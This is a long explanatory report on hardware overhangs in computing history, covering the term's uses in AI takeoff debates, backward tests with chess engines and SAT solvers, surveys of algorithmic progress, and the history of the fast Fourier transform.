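# When better algorithms met idle hardware: past cases, how fast capability spread, and what they suggest about sudden jumps in AI

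## What a hardware overhang is, and why past cases are consulted

A hardware overhang occurs when machines that could run a much more capable system exist before anyone has the method to do it. The term comes from debates about artificial intelligence (AI), where people use it to argue that progress could be sudden. If the only thing missing is an idea, the machines needed to use it will already exist when someone finds it. Computing has gone through roughly similar episodes before, and they are the closest thing to evidence on whether AI could advance this way.

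### Algorithms, computing power and cost

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, exact enough for a machine to carry out. Most problems can be solved by more than one algorithm, and some can take far more work than others. For example, one way to alphabetize a list of N names is to count, for each name, how many of the others come before it, and use that count to place it. This method compares each name with the N − 1 others, so it takes about N² comparisons.

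Another way is to sort the names in pairs, merge the pairs into sorted fours, the fours into eights, and so on until one list remains. When two sorted lists are merged, the next name is always at the front of one or the other, so each round takes at most N comparisons. The lists double in length each round, so the number of rounds is the number of doublings from 1 to N, or the base-2 logarithm of N. The total is about N log N comparisons.

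For a thousand names, that is a million comparisons against ten thousand, a hundredfold reduction. For a million names, it is a trillion against twenty million, a 50,000-fold reduction. The same machine, making a million comparisons a second, would need eleven and a half days for the trillion and twenty seconds for the twenty million. The reduction grows with N, so a quoted speed-up means little without the problem size.

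Computing power is the rate at which a machine works, in operations per second. In science and AI, the operation usually counted is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) equates 5,000 trillion FLOPs per second with five H100s, a chip that Nvidia makes for AI, so one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ per second. Ten thousand H100s at full speed would take nearly four months to perform 10²⁶ operations. Writers on AI use "compute" for both the rate and the total number of operations.

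The price of computing power has fallen for decades. Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's 1965 observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady pace. In the popular version, the computing power a dollar buys doubles every eighteen months to two years. For AI chips the recent pace is a little slower. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives a growth rate of 1.37 times a year for operations per dollar, which is a doubling every 2.2 years. It also has spending on the largest training runs growing 3.5 times a year and the efficiency of training algorithms growing threefold a year. So most of the growth in operations used in those runs comes from bigger budgets. At either pace, chips would need more than twenty years of falling prices to match the 50,000-fold saving on a million names.

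A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip, first sold for video games, that does many simple calculations at once. An ordinary processor is better at long chains of steps in which each depends on the last. A GPU helps only when the work can be split into pieces that can run independently, so how much a machine can do depends partly on the method written for it.

Training compute is the computation a developer uses to build an AI model, adjusting billions of numbers until the model does well on examples. Inference compute is the computation needed each time someone uses the finished model. Training takes far more. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang*, a post by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, guessed that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, took about 10,000 GPUs to train and about eight to run. If that is anywhere near right, the GPUs used to train GPT-4 could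 then run more than a thousand copies of it.

### Three uses of one word

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was an early user of the term "hardware overhang". In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) pointed out that a processor of the day ran at two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times. People did not know how to use such machines for thinking, and Yudkowsky thought that finding out might bring "a huge, discontinuous jolt". In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) treated the same worry as a question about timing ("singularity" here means a runaway burst of AI progress). The day after their conference talk, Sandberg (2010) set out the reasoning in *Why early singularities are softer*.

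If hardware is the bottleneck, the first AI as capable as a person will need about as much computing power as the richest project can afford. Nothing will be left over to run more copies, and further growth will have to wait for more chips. If software is the bottleneck, chips will keep getting cheaper for years after they are good enough, and when the software arrives, its owner can run many copies at once, or a few very fast ones. The change is therefore gradual if the software arrives early and abrupt if it arrives late. For example, if the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.37 each year, the owner of software that arrives ten years late can run roughly 23 copies for what one would have cost at the start.

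This can be called the copies sense of "hardware overhang". It is a claim about inference, and it was the standard meaning for a long time. Salamon (2011) gave a version of it in a short essay on how fast AI might move after reaching human level. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, told general readers that copies of such an AI could spread across the world's cheap computers and soon outnumber people. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) similarly defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software.

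More recently, people have used "overhang" to describe how much bigger leading laboratories could quickly make their largest training runs. AI Impacts would measure this scale-up overhang in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute. People arguing about whether to pause AI development use the word in this sense, because factories would keep making chips during a pause.

The economist Li Gan models a pause in research in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). In one scenario, a laboratory's compute doubles every six months, so after halting research for a year it has four times as much. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the laboratory could then move at twice its old speed at any given level of capability. Or it could retrace its old path at the old speed, a year late, using an eighth of its compute where it once needed half, and give the rest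 to safety research or to customers. On these assumptions, a pause makes faster research possible, but the laboratory may not choose to go faster.

This is still disputed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a 2026 summary of his views, the philosopher Toby Ord thinks a moratorium could backfire, partly by letting compute accumulate. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI about as broadly able as a person.) It is unclear how much the accumulated compute would matter. The post on cruxes places the likely outcome between two simple pictures, one in which a laboratory jumps to where it would have been without the pause and one in which it resumes at its old rate. A laboratory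 might not catch up fully because laboratories learn by doing, and a run of 10²⁸ operations goes better for a team that has already done one of 10²⁷.

In the remaining use, an overhang exists when new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry that members of that internet forum were editing in October 2012, defines the term this way. Its example is a standard production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, according to a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000.

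That is a huge gain, but the two totals alone don't show whether it came steadily or in one or two leaps. Spread evenly over fifteen years, a 43,000-fold gain is a doubling every year, compared with about 1.6 times a year for the hardware. The figure also comes from only one benchmark. Chess is a second example. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke reports that a modern chess program on a 1994 desktop processor plays at the level of Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

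The meaning of "overhang" has kept changing. Thompson's *Frontier Overhangs* (2026) applies it to problems that advancing models create for the companies building them, and Reed, summarising a 2026 podcast interview, mentions a "product overhang", meaning that society has barely begun to use the models it has. Well before this, Stein-Perlman complained in *Taboo "compute overhang"* that the term had no agreed definition. Stein-Perlman's friends defined it in different ways, most commonly as there already being enough hardware for human-level AI. Stein-Perlman thought this definition useless, because very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods, so a claim about hardware means nothing unless it also specifies how good the methods are. A commenter replied with a list of seven things they used the word for. Stein-Perlman preferred the scale-up sense if people had to choose one,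 but mainly advised avoiding the term or defining it every time.

Following that advice, this report uses "hardware overhang" on its own in the algorithmic sense, in which a new method gets far more out of machines that already exist. The copies sense and the scale-up sense are labeled wherever they come up. The algorithmic sense is the default because new algorithms have arrived on old machines often enough to study. A good precedent for the scale-up sense would be a technology whose main input grew steadily until some outside force stopped it for a while, and the post on cruxes expresses doubt that great examples exist.

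### The argument, and what to ask of each case

These cases bear on the following argument. Machines get cheaper and more numerous whether or not anyone knows the best way to use them. At some point, a single insight lets people get far more out of them. Because the machines are already in place, capability jumps above its earlier trend instead of climbing along it. The insight is easy to copy and suitable machines are widespread, so everyone who owns them soon gains the new capability. If human-level AI requires only such an insight, it could arrive with little warning and be everywhere shortly afterwards.

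Each step of that argument is partly a claim about how technology develops, and critics who find the argument too quick have mostly disputed those claims. In the comments under *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's notes on Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about machines that surpass people, one participant granted that a key insight might come last, after everything else was ready, but thought this "seems to rarely happen at a large scale". Another suspected that developers would already have used up any spare hardware on the way to human-level AI. Both claims can be checked against the record, at least for other technologies.

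In each case, we need to check whether the hardware was really idle, because the word can also describe machines that are busy with a wasteful method, busy with something else entirely, or not yet bought. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) includes a made-up disclosure to show how an AI company might report its use of compute. In it, 7 per cent of the company's machines are idle and 64 per cent are working on making models more capable. If real companies are similar, an overhang in AI today would have to come mostly from inefficient use of the busy machines.

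Another question is how large the gain was on problems of the size people actually had, compared with how fast the field was already improving. A thousandfold speed-up on a problem nobody needed to solve would matter little, and so would a tenfold gain in a field that got ten times faster every few years anyway.

Another reason to consult past cases is to see how fast new methods spread. The overhang argument depends on a method spreading as fast as the idea behind it. But a method may also need data, software, a standard or a network of other users before it is useful, and those can take years to appear even when the idea is quick to explain.

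The cases are the fast Fourier transform, a quick way to break a signal into its frequencies; public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secrets; deep learning on GPUs; and, more recently, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People remember these cases because they worked, so the list will tend to make new methods look more powerful and more sudden than they usually are. A slow or modest case on the list is therefore stronger evidence against the overhang argument than a fast, dramatic one is for it.

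## Three kinds of idle hardware and how to measure them

Hardware can be idle in three ways, which this report calls wasted, convertible and unspent capacity.

### Wasted, convertible and unspent capacity

Wasted capacity consists of machines that are busy but running a far less efficient method than they could. In *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, the opening lecture of an MIT course on writing fast software, Leiserson (2018) multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 grids of numbers on a rented server. A short Python program takes 21,042 seconds, or nearly six hours. It performs about six million FLOPs a second, 0.00075 per cent of the 836 billion the server can in principle perform. Leiserson then switches to a faster language, reorders the steps so that the numbers the processor needs next are close by in memory, lets the compiler optimize the code, and spreads the work over all eighteen of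 the server's cores. The job now takes about three seconds.

The Python program uses only one core, so most of that server was also idle in the ordinary sense. If its owner starts eighteen such jobs, every core is busy for six hours, other users have to wait, and the owner may well rent another server. Yet the first server is still doing only about 0.013 per cent of what it could do.

Convertible capacity is hardware, such as phones, that was built for another purpose but can run a new method. In *Komodo 8*, Silver (2014) put one of the strongest chess programs of the day on a 2013 phone and played it against Deep Shredder 10, a leading program of 2006, on a desktop that ran chess software about fifty times faster. The phone won four games and drew two. Six games is a small sample, but the result is consistent with the later report in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) that any budget smartphone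 can now beat a world champion.

Unspent capacity is hardware that existing budgets could buy or reassign to a method but that nobody has yet used for it. An architect's office has some if its computers sit idle every night. If a program that tested thousands of variations on a floor plan became worth running, the office could start it that evening and buy a few more computers out of this year's equipment budget.

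A single machine can fall into more than one category, but the distinction is still useful because each kind of capacity takes a different amount of work to release. Wasted capacity becomes available as soon as people replace the program, which may take only a download. Convertible capacity becomes available only after someone rewrites the method for a machine that works differently. For unspent capacity, someone has to approve the spending, and a large order also needs a factory with chips to sell.

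Unspent, convertible and wasted capacity need different measurements. Budgets and sales figures give a rough estimate of unspent capacity, and one can estimate convertible capacity by counting machines and trying the new method on one of them. Wasted capacity is harder to measure because it requires comparing the method in use with a better one that may not exist yet.

### Running a new chess program on old machines

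A backward test avoids this problem because it is run after someone has found the better method. The tester runs that method on old machines, or on a modern machine slowed to their speed, to find the earliest date it would have reached a fixed standard. If people using the methods of their time reached the same standard ten years after that date, the overhang was ten years.

Chess suits this test because programmers have worked on it for a long time and because it has an accepted measure of strength, the Elo rating. Only differences between ratings are meaningful. A player rated D points above an opponent should score a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the available points, with a draw counting as half a point. A 100-point lead gives an expected score of 64 per cent, and a 400-point lead gives 91 per cent. *PAWN* (2026) gives estimated ratings of 2747 for the first version of Stockfish, a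 free program that has been at or near the top for more than a decade, and 3692 for Stockfish 18. By the formula, the first version would average less than half a point per hundred games against Stockfish 18.

Ratings are relative to a particular pool of players, though. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) warns that the lists of chess programs and the list of human players share only their units, so a program rated 1800 isn't directly comparable to a person rated 1800. Any claim that a program has "reached Kasparov's level", about 2850, therefore involves some error.

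Hippke's 2020 experiment used Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016. A chess program looks ahead through possible positions, scores them, and picks the move that leads to the best one it can force. A slower computer examines fewer positions in the time allowed, so Hippke made a modern computer play like an old one by capping the number of positions Stockfish could examine.

Stockfish 8 played 10,000 matches against restricted copies of itself and against a range of older programs, which tied the results to known ratings. Hippke then converted positions into millions of instructions per second (MIPS), a rough measure of processor speed, and matched the MIPS figures to the years when processors of that speed went on sale. Hippke estimated that the error in the compute figures was perhaps 20 per cent and certainly below 50.

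Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400 when it ran at about 140,000 MIPS. Its rating fell to Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS, a two-thousandth of that speed. Intel's 486-DX4, a desktop processor from 1994, ran at about 70 MIPS. In 1997, Deep Blue used 30 processors and 480 chips built specially for chess.

Ordinary desktop programs took much longer to get there. Hippke put the overhang at slightly more than ten years at its widest, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute. The two figures are roughly consistent if computing power doubles every eighteen months, which gives a factor of 100 in ten years and 1,000 in fifteen.

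The overhang shrinks on very slow machines. Stockfish 8 had a smaller lead over programs of the period on the 386 processors of the late 1980s than on mid-1990s processors. Hippke's explanation is that a very slow machine can't do much with any method. This is probably because of how chess programs search. Each extra move of look-ahead multiplies the number of positions, so a program that can examine only a few thousand can't look far ahead. Modern programs are good largely because they skip lines that aren't worth following, and a shallow search has few of those to skip.

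### Checking the chess result

Hippke redid the experiment in July 2021 and published the method in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. On a public rating list, Stockfish 8 had a rating of 3302 when it could examine 17.5 million positions per move. A modern machine examines that many in a little over two seconds, so Hippke had the program play 90-second games against a copy with 45 seconds, then kept halving the time, for twelve halvings in all. The first halving lowered the rating by 14 points, and the last, down to 4,300 positions per move, lowered it by 335.

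This time Hippke dated the results with Stockfish speeds recorded on old computers instead of MIPS figures. This moved the date of the hardware needed to reach Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997. Desktop programs of the time reached that level in about 2006, so the overhang was again about ten years. Hippke now read the 2020 graph as showing closer to fifteen years, and thought the new estimate of ten was more accurate.

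The date isn't precise, since a change in how to rate old processors had moved it by several years. Two things also suggest that 1997 is too late. First, the post lists a 1995 Pentium that examined 6,200 positions a second. At three minutes a move, the pace of the match with Deep Blue, that makes 1.1 million positions, and the post's results give Stockfish 8 a rating of about 3200 at that number. The 1997 date seems to assume much faster games. Second, Hippke's new ladder is based only on games Stockfish played against itself, and such games exaggerate differences in rating. Slowing Stockfish down may therefore have weakened it less than the ladder shows, in which case it could have matched Kasparov on a weaker machine.

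The result also depends on the program. For Stockfish 8, the gain from doubling the compute fell below 70 rating points at about one million positions per move. In a similar experiment with Houdini 3, a rival from 2013, this happened only above four million.

A test in one direction also mixes two kinds of progress. Programmers write for the machines they have, so part of a new program's advantage comes from fitting a bigger computer, and that part would not have helped anyone in 1997. To separate the two, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a pair of matches in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* and offered up to $10,000 to anyone who ran them well.

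One way to compare an old program with a new one is to run the old program on its old hardware and find the least compute with which the new program can beat it. This measures improvement on the task the old programmers were working on. The other way is to run the new program on new hardware and find how much compute the old program would need to compete, which also counts the new program's better fit to big machines. In Christiano's made-up example, the new program wins with 1 per cent of the old hardware, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware. The overhang on the old machines would then be a factor of 100, so quoting the 10,000 would exaggerate it a hundredfold.

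Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. This factor, the increase in compute that an old method needs to match a new one, is called the compute-equivalent gain. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster over those eight years, and eight times the compute closed 189 rating points of the gap between the two versions. That was half of the 379-point gap on a list that rates many programs, and 30 per cent of the 631-point gap that Stockfish's developers found by playing versions against each other.

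Hippke also had to slow Stockfish 13 by a factor of about 27 to bring it level with Stockfish 3. This estimate comes from only ten games, but it suggests that a better fit to bigger machines accounted for little of Stockfish's improvement over those eight years.

The gap was much wider for Rebel 6, a strong commercial program of the 1990s rated 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. Hippke ran it on a modern processor, which gave it about 200 times the compute, but in 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 it won none and drew 18. The result put Rebel at about 2690 on modern hardware. Faster machines therefore accounted for 274 of the 1,215 points between Rebel on its Pentium and Stockfish on a 2020 computer, or 23 per cent, and better software accounted for the rest. To play Stockfish evenly, Rebel needed 21 seconds a move to Stockfish's fortieth of a second, or 800 times as long.

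Hippke didn't think any fixed split between hardware and software was right. Extra compute adds fewer and fewer points, so hardware's share falls as the period gets longer, from about half over ten years to about 22 per cent over twenty-five.

None of this shows how suddenly the capacity came into use, and in chess that happened mostly gradually. Stockfish's developers test changes on Fishtest, a shared network of computers that plays games around the clock. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), which charts the program's efficiency over time, finds one notable jump, in 2020, when Stockfish began to score positions with a small neural network. So a backward test can find a ten-year overhang in a field where no single release delivered ten years of progress.

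### SAT solvers

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tried the two-way design on a problem with industrial uses. A SAT solver takes a logical formula with many true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the whole formula true. Engineers use such solvers to check chip designs, for example. One team consisted of new solvers, from 2016 and 2019, running on a 1999 Pentium III desktop. The other consisted of solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 server. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 formulas. This is how many they solved, along with the results for each solver on machines of its own era:

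| Solver | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers, from 2019, solved 94 formulas on average on the old 1999 machine, leaving about half unsolved. The old solvers averaged 80 on the new machine. Each group solved 124 if we count every formula that at least one of its solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that software had contributed at least as much as hardware over the twenty years. But neither alone came close to what the two achieved together.

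A cleaner comparison uses programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote solvers in a uniform style to represent successive methods. One uses the approach that dominated until the late 1990s, in which the solver tries a value and backs up when it leads to a contradiction. It solved 6 formulas on the 1999 machine and 4 on the 2019 machine, so twenty years of hardware improvements did not help it. Knuth's solver for the next approach, which also learns a rule from each contradiction to avoid repeating it, solved 31 on the 1999 machine. By this comparison, the wasted capacity looks very large. But when a separate program simplified the formulas beforehand, the older method solved 45 on the 2019 machine, more than the newer method solved on the 1999 machine, so a small addition to the software made the extra hardware useful.

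A later test of the same kind in linear programming, the field of the 43,000-fold gain from 1988 to 2003, found a far smaller gain. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) summarizes the test, which found that hardware had become about 20 times faster, while software had improved by a factor of about nine on standard problems and about 50 on harder ones where some answers must be whole numbers.

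### Algorithms in general

Chess, SAT solving and linear programming may not be typical fields, because they all have competitions or standard benchmarks and people who care about the results. In 2013, Katja Grace compared hardware and software progress in several such fields and found that software gains were 50 to 100 per cent as large as hardware gains. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that Grace suggested treating these estimates as optimistic, partly because fast-moving problems get more attention and problems with good measures are more likely to progress quickly.

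*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) used a broader sample of 113 algorithm families, drawn from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. A family is all the known ways to solve one problem. Sherry and Thompson compared how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, as in the earlier example of alphabetizing names, instead of running programs.

About half of the families had seen little or no improvement, while 14 per cent had improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year. In that 14 per cent, the number of steps typically grew exponentially with problem size under the first known method but not under a later one, a difference that more hardware could not have made up for.

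How fast algorithms improved depended heavily on problem size. On problems with a thousand items, 18 per cent of algorithm families improved faster than hardware, compared with 30 per cent at a million items and 43 per cent at a billion. The median family improved by 6, 15 and 28 per cent a year at those sizes, and would have overtaken hardware only at about a trillion items.

Hardware improved smoothly, but the algorithms improved in large, rare steps. A family averaged only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Sometimes several came close together. For the problem of finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, which has uses in genetics, the best method went from about n³ steps to n² to n log n to n between 1977 and 1982. On a list of a million numbers, the move from n³ to n² alone cuts the number of steps by a factor of a million. The overhang argument depends on this pattern,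 but judging by this sample, most problems never had such an improvement.

For these figures, Sherry and Thompson counted only methods that guarantee an exact answer, and judged them by their worst case. They left out savings in memory and gains from splitting work across processors. They also ignored constant factors, which are savings that stay the same at every problem size. Counting the steps in more detail, which they could do for 65 per cent of the families, made almost no difference. But Leiserson's program became nearly 7,000 times faster while doing the same arithmetic, and by this measure it didn't improve at all. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) adds that methods which settle for a nearly right answer can bring gains many orders of magnitude larger than improvements to exact ones.

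### Where the backward test can mislead

A slow processor can run almost any program if the user waits long enough, but a machine without enough memory may not be able to run it. Hippke let Stockfish 8 use a gigabyte of memory, which hardly any desktop computer had in 1994. Hippke's tests suggested that memory makes little difference to Stockfish, and that correcting for this would probably shorten the overhang by less than a year.

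Memory limited the SAT experiment. Fichte and colleagues couldn't go further back than a 1999 machine, because modern operating systems and solvers together need about a gigabyte, and they left out some recent competition formulas that were too large for old hardware. The comparison therefore covers only problems that fit in the older machine's memory. New algorithms don't generally ease this limit. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (2025) found that in nearly 80 per cent of algorithm families, the way memory needs grow with problem size hadn't improved since the original algorithm.

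Neural networks make the choice of old machine matter more. Leela Chess Zero, a program built around one, reaches a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, but Stockfish 8 gets there with about half the compute. The neural program gains more than Stockfish from additional compute and loses more when compute is scarce, especially without a GPU, and old machines may be unable to run the larger networks at all. A method can thus be the best one on new hardware and a poor one on old hardware, in which case the old hardware was never waiting for it. The design of the network matters too. Stockfish's own is small and suits ordinary processors. (Backward tests of neural networks in other fields come up with the cases on deep learning and transformers.)

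A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that KataGo, a neural program for the board game Go, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core while looking at just one line of play per move. Older programs can't reach that level even on large clusters. Training KataGo takes far more computation than playing, and the commenter thought training it on ordinary processors was implausible, let alone on twenty-year-old ones.

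The same is true to a lesser extent of ordinary chess programs. Developers chose Stockfish's settings by playing huge numbers of test games on Fishtest, with far more compute than a chess programmer had in 1994. Stockfish 13 also contains a trained network, so the 32-fold and 800-fold gains include the benefit of that training. Christiano had asked testers to leave out such knowledge, or at least estimate its effect, if producing it took more compute than the old programmers could have obtained. Hippke left out stored opening moves and endgame tables, but the tuning is hard to remove from a finished program. A desktop computer of the mid-1990s may have been able to run Stockfish 8, but a team with only such computers probably couldn't have made it, which weakens chess as evidence that only a clever idea was missing.

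Tuning can also bias the test the other way. MapleSat19 won a 2019 solver competition and solved the most formulas on the new machine, but on the old one it did worse than the other two solvers on its team. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, but suspected that its developers had fitted it closely to modern hardware. Hippke likewise ran Stockfish 8 unchanged, and guessed that a version rewritten for old processors might be a few times faster. Fichte and colleagues decided against an open contest for such rewriting, since it would favor the new solvers unless somebody put equal effort into the old ones.

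The other difficulty is that an overhang can be measured only in hindsight. Nobody could have measured the one in chess in 1997, because nobody had Stockfish 8. A test run today likewise can't account for better programs that come later. By the time Hippke published the first results, Stockfish 11 was about 150 points stronger than Stockfish 8 at modern speeds. Hippke guessed that most of that gain would disappear on a 486 and that the total saving would stay below three orders of magnitude.

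A backward test can therefore show the minimum amount of capacity that was going to waste. Setting an upper limit requires a proof that no better method exists, and chess programmers have no such proof. *The Impact of Approximation* reports that about half of the algorithm families in one dataset already have exact methods whose growth in steps nobody can improve on.

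## The fast Fourier transform: busy machines running a wasteful method

In April 1965 James Cooley, a mathematician at IBM, and John Tukey, a statistician at Princeton and Bell Labs, published a quick way to break a signal into its frequencies, known as the fast Fourier transform (FFT). For a record of a thousand numbers, it takes about a hundredth of the arithmetic of the obvious method, and it ran on computers that laboratories already owned, so it should fit the overhang argument as well as any case does.

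### From N² operations to N log N

A computer stores a recording of a sound, or of the ground shaking, as a list of N numbers, each giving the height of the signal at one moment. The same list can be written as a sum of waves at N evenly spaced frequencies, and the Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave it contains. A big earthquake, for example, leaves the whole Earth ringing for days, and the transform of a seismograph record has sharp peaks at the frequencies of that ringing.

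The obvious method takes the waves one at a time. For each wave, it multiplies every number in the list by the height of the wave at the same moment and adds up the products. If one multiplication and one addition together count as an operation, each wave takes N operations and all N waves take N². In symbols, the amount of wave k is

X(k) = the sum, over j from 0 to N − 1, of x(j) · W^(jk)

where x(j) is the number at position j and W = e^(−2πi/N). W is a complex number, which carries a sine and a cosine together. Its Nth power is 1, so its powers repeat after N steps. The N² multiplications therefore use only N different powers of W, and the obvious method does much of its work many times over.

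To avoid the repetition, put the numbers at even positions in one list and those at odd positions in another. Let E(k) and O(k) be the transforms of these two half-length lists. Then, for k from 0 to N/2 − 1,

X(k) = E(k) + W^k · O(k)

X(k + N/2) = E(k) − W^k · O(k)

The first line holds because W² is the constant for a transform of N/2 points, so the terms at even positions add up to E(k). Each term at an odd position has an extra factor of W^k, which moves in front of O(k). The second line holds because E and O repeat after N/2 steps, while W^(N/2) is −1, which reverses the sign of the last term. The two half-length transforms therefore give both halves of the answer.

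For N = 1,024, the obvious method needs 1,048,576 operations. Splitting the problem once leaves two 512-point transforms, which take 524,288 operations together, plus 1,024 to combine them. Splitting each half again brings the total down to 264,192. After ten splits, each list holds a single number, which is its own transform, so only the ten rounds of combining remain. At 1,024 operations a round, the total is 10,240, about a hundredth of the original. The general count is N log₂ N, and the pattern is the same as in merging sorted lists of names.

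Janine Connes, who was computing infrared spectra from astronomical measurements, had records of about 512,000 points. The obvious method would need 262 billion operations for each record. The fast Fourier transform needs roughly N log₂ N operations for N points, or 9.7 million here, which is 27,000 times fewer. *The Re-Discovery of the Fast Fourier Transform Algorithm* (Cooley, 1987) gives the factor as about 12,800.

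The difference probably comes from how the operations are counted. *The Fast Fourier Transform and Its Applications* (Cooley, Lewis and Welch, 1969) gives the number of operations as N times the sum of the factors of N. When N is a power of two, this is 2N log₂ N. Rounding log₂ N up to 20 gives 40 operations per point, and 512,000 divided by 40 is exactly 12,800. The higher count includes multiplications by 1 and −1, which a good program skips.

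### Were the machines idle?

Cooley wrote that computers in 1965 were "saturated with work" and that manufacturers sold them as fast as they could build them. But the computers wasted some of their capacity doing Fourier transforms the slow way. According to Cooley and colleagues, programs were using up hundreds of hours of computer time on procedures that needed something like N² operations.

Hundreds of hours is a lot for one laboratory, but that figure doesn't show what share of all computing was spent on transforms. The FFT multiplied a computer's capacity for one kind of job, so if a computing center spent a tenth of its hours on transforms, even an instantaneous method would have freed only that tenth.

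Many people had also arranged their work to avoid large Fourier transforms. In the 1950s Tukey helped develop a method of estimating spectra without them, because they took so much computing, and Cooley wrote a program for it in 1953. At MIT, Thomas Stockham, Charles Rader and others had digital methods for processing speech, music and images, but the amount of computing required made them hard to use. The FFT made new work possible for people like these, but saved them little computer time because they had spent so little on large transforms.

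Even without a backward test, earlier machines could almost certainly have run the method, because people had already used versions of it on much weaker equipment, including desk calculators in 1942 and punched-card machines in 1948. Memory was no obstacle at ordinary sizes either, because Cooley's program wrote each round of results over the previous one and needed no extra working space. By 1965, high-speed electronic computers had been in use for only about twelve years, and they had been running the wasteful method for about that long.

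Whether twelve years is a fair measure of the overhang depends on how many people had large data sets to transform. Cook's blog post *The Fast Fourier Transform (FFT) and big data* quotes a footnote by the mathematician Daniel Rockmore, who says Cooley told him that before 1965 very few people had considered data sets large enough for the growth in operations to matter. For 32 numbers, the FFT's speedup, roughly N/log₂ N, is only about six. The computers of the early 1950s could have run the FFT, but few users' transforms would have run a hundred times faster.

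### How people missed a method that was already in print

Carl Friedrich Gauss used the method in the nineteenth century to calculate the orbits of asteroids from equally spaced observations (Rockmore, 1999, *The FFT*). It appeared only in his collected works, in an 1866 volume, and in Latin, which Cooley couldn't read when he eventually got a copy.

Carl Runge and Hermann König's 1924 textbook included the doubling step, which builds a transform of 2N points from two transforms of N points. Karl Stumpff's handbooks from the 1930s showed in a few places how to build larger transforms from smaller ones, and left readers to generalize. People who computed Fourier series certainly used these books, so obscurity can't fully explain why slower methods remained in use.

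The better explanation is that doubling wasn't much use at the sizes people worked with. Runge, König and Stumpff wrote mainly about shortcuts based on the symmetry of sines and cosines, which cut the work by a factor of four, eight or a little more. With a factor of eight, the shortcut takes N²/8 operations, which is fewer than doubling's N log₂ N when N is below about 44. A person with a desk calculator and 24 numbers would need 72 operations with the shortcut and 110 with doubling. At N = 1,024, which nobody was going to do by hand, the shortcut would need 131,072 operations, almost thirteen times as many as the FFT.

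In 1942 G. C. Danielson and Cornelius Lanczos went further, in a paper on the scattering of X-rays from liquids. They described the doubling step clearly and gave times for working by hand: 10 minutes for 8 coefficients, 25 for 16, 60 for 32 and 140 for 64. If each doubling of the problem had quadrupled the work, 64 coefficients would have taken 640 minutes. They wrote, "If desired, this reduction process can be applied twice or three times." A computer would apply it ten or twenty times, but they were thinking of a person at a desk, and they valued the step as much for checking accuracy as for saving labor. The paper appeared in the *Journal of the Franklin Institute*, which few numerical analysts read, and Lanczos gave it only a few words and a footnote in his 1956 book on applied analysis.

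L. H. Thomas, who worked at IBM's laboratory at Columbia University and was later Cooley's thesis adviser, did a large Fourier calculation on punched-card machines in 1948 and described it in print in 1963. He had found Stumpff's book in the library and generalized from it. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, published a full account of a very similar idea in 1958. Both methods split N into factors that have no common divisor. Such factors can't all be small, which limits the saving. The only such split of 1,000 is 8 times 125, which cuts a million operations to 133,000.

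When electronic computers arrived, programmers coded the well-known desk-calculator methods instead of reconsidering the neglected one, even though they were now working with enough points for it to be much faster. Fast machines may also have made efficiency seem less urgent. Cooley tells of someone in 1952 asking a professor of numerical analysis why anyone should work on faster algorithms now that large electronic computers had arrived.

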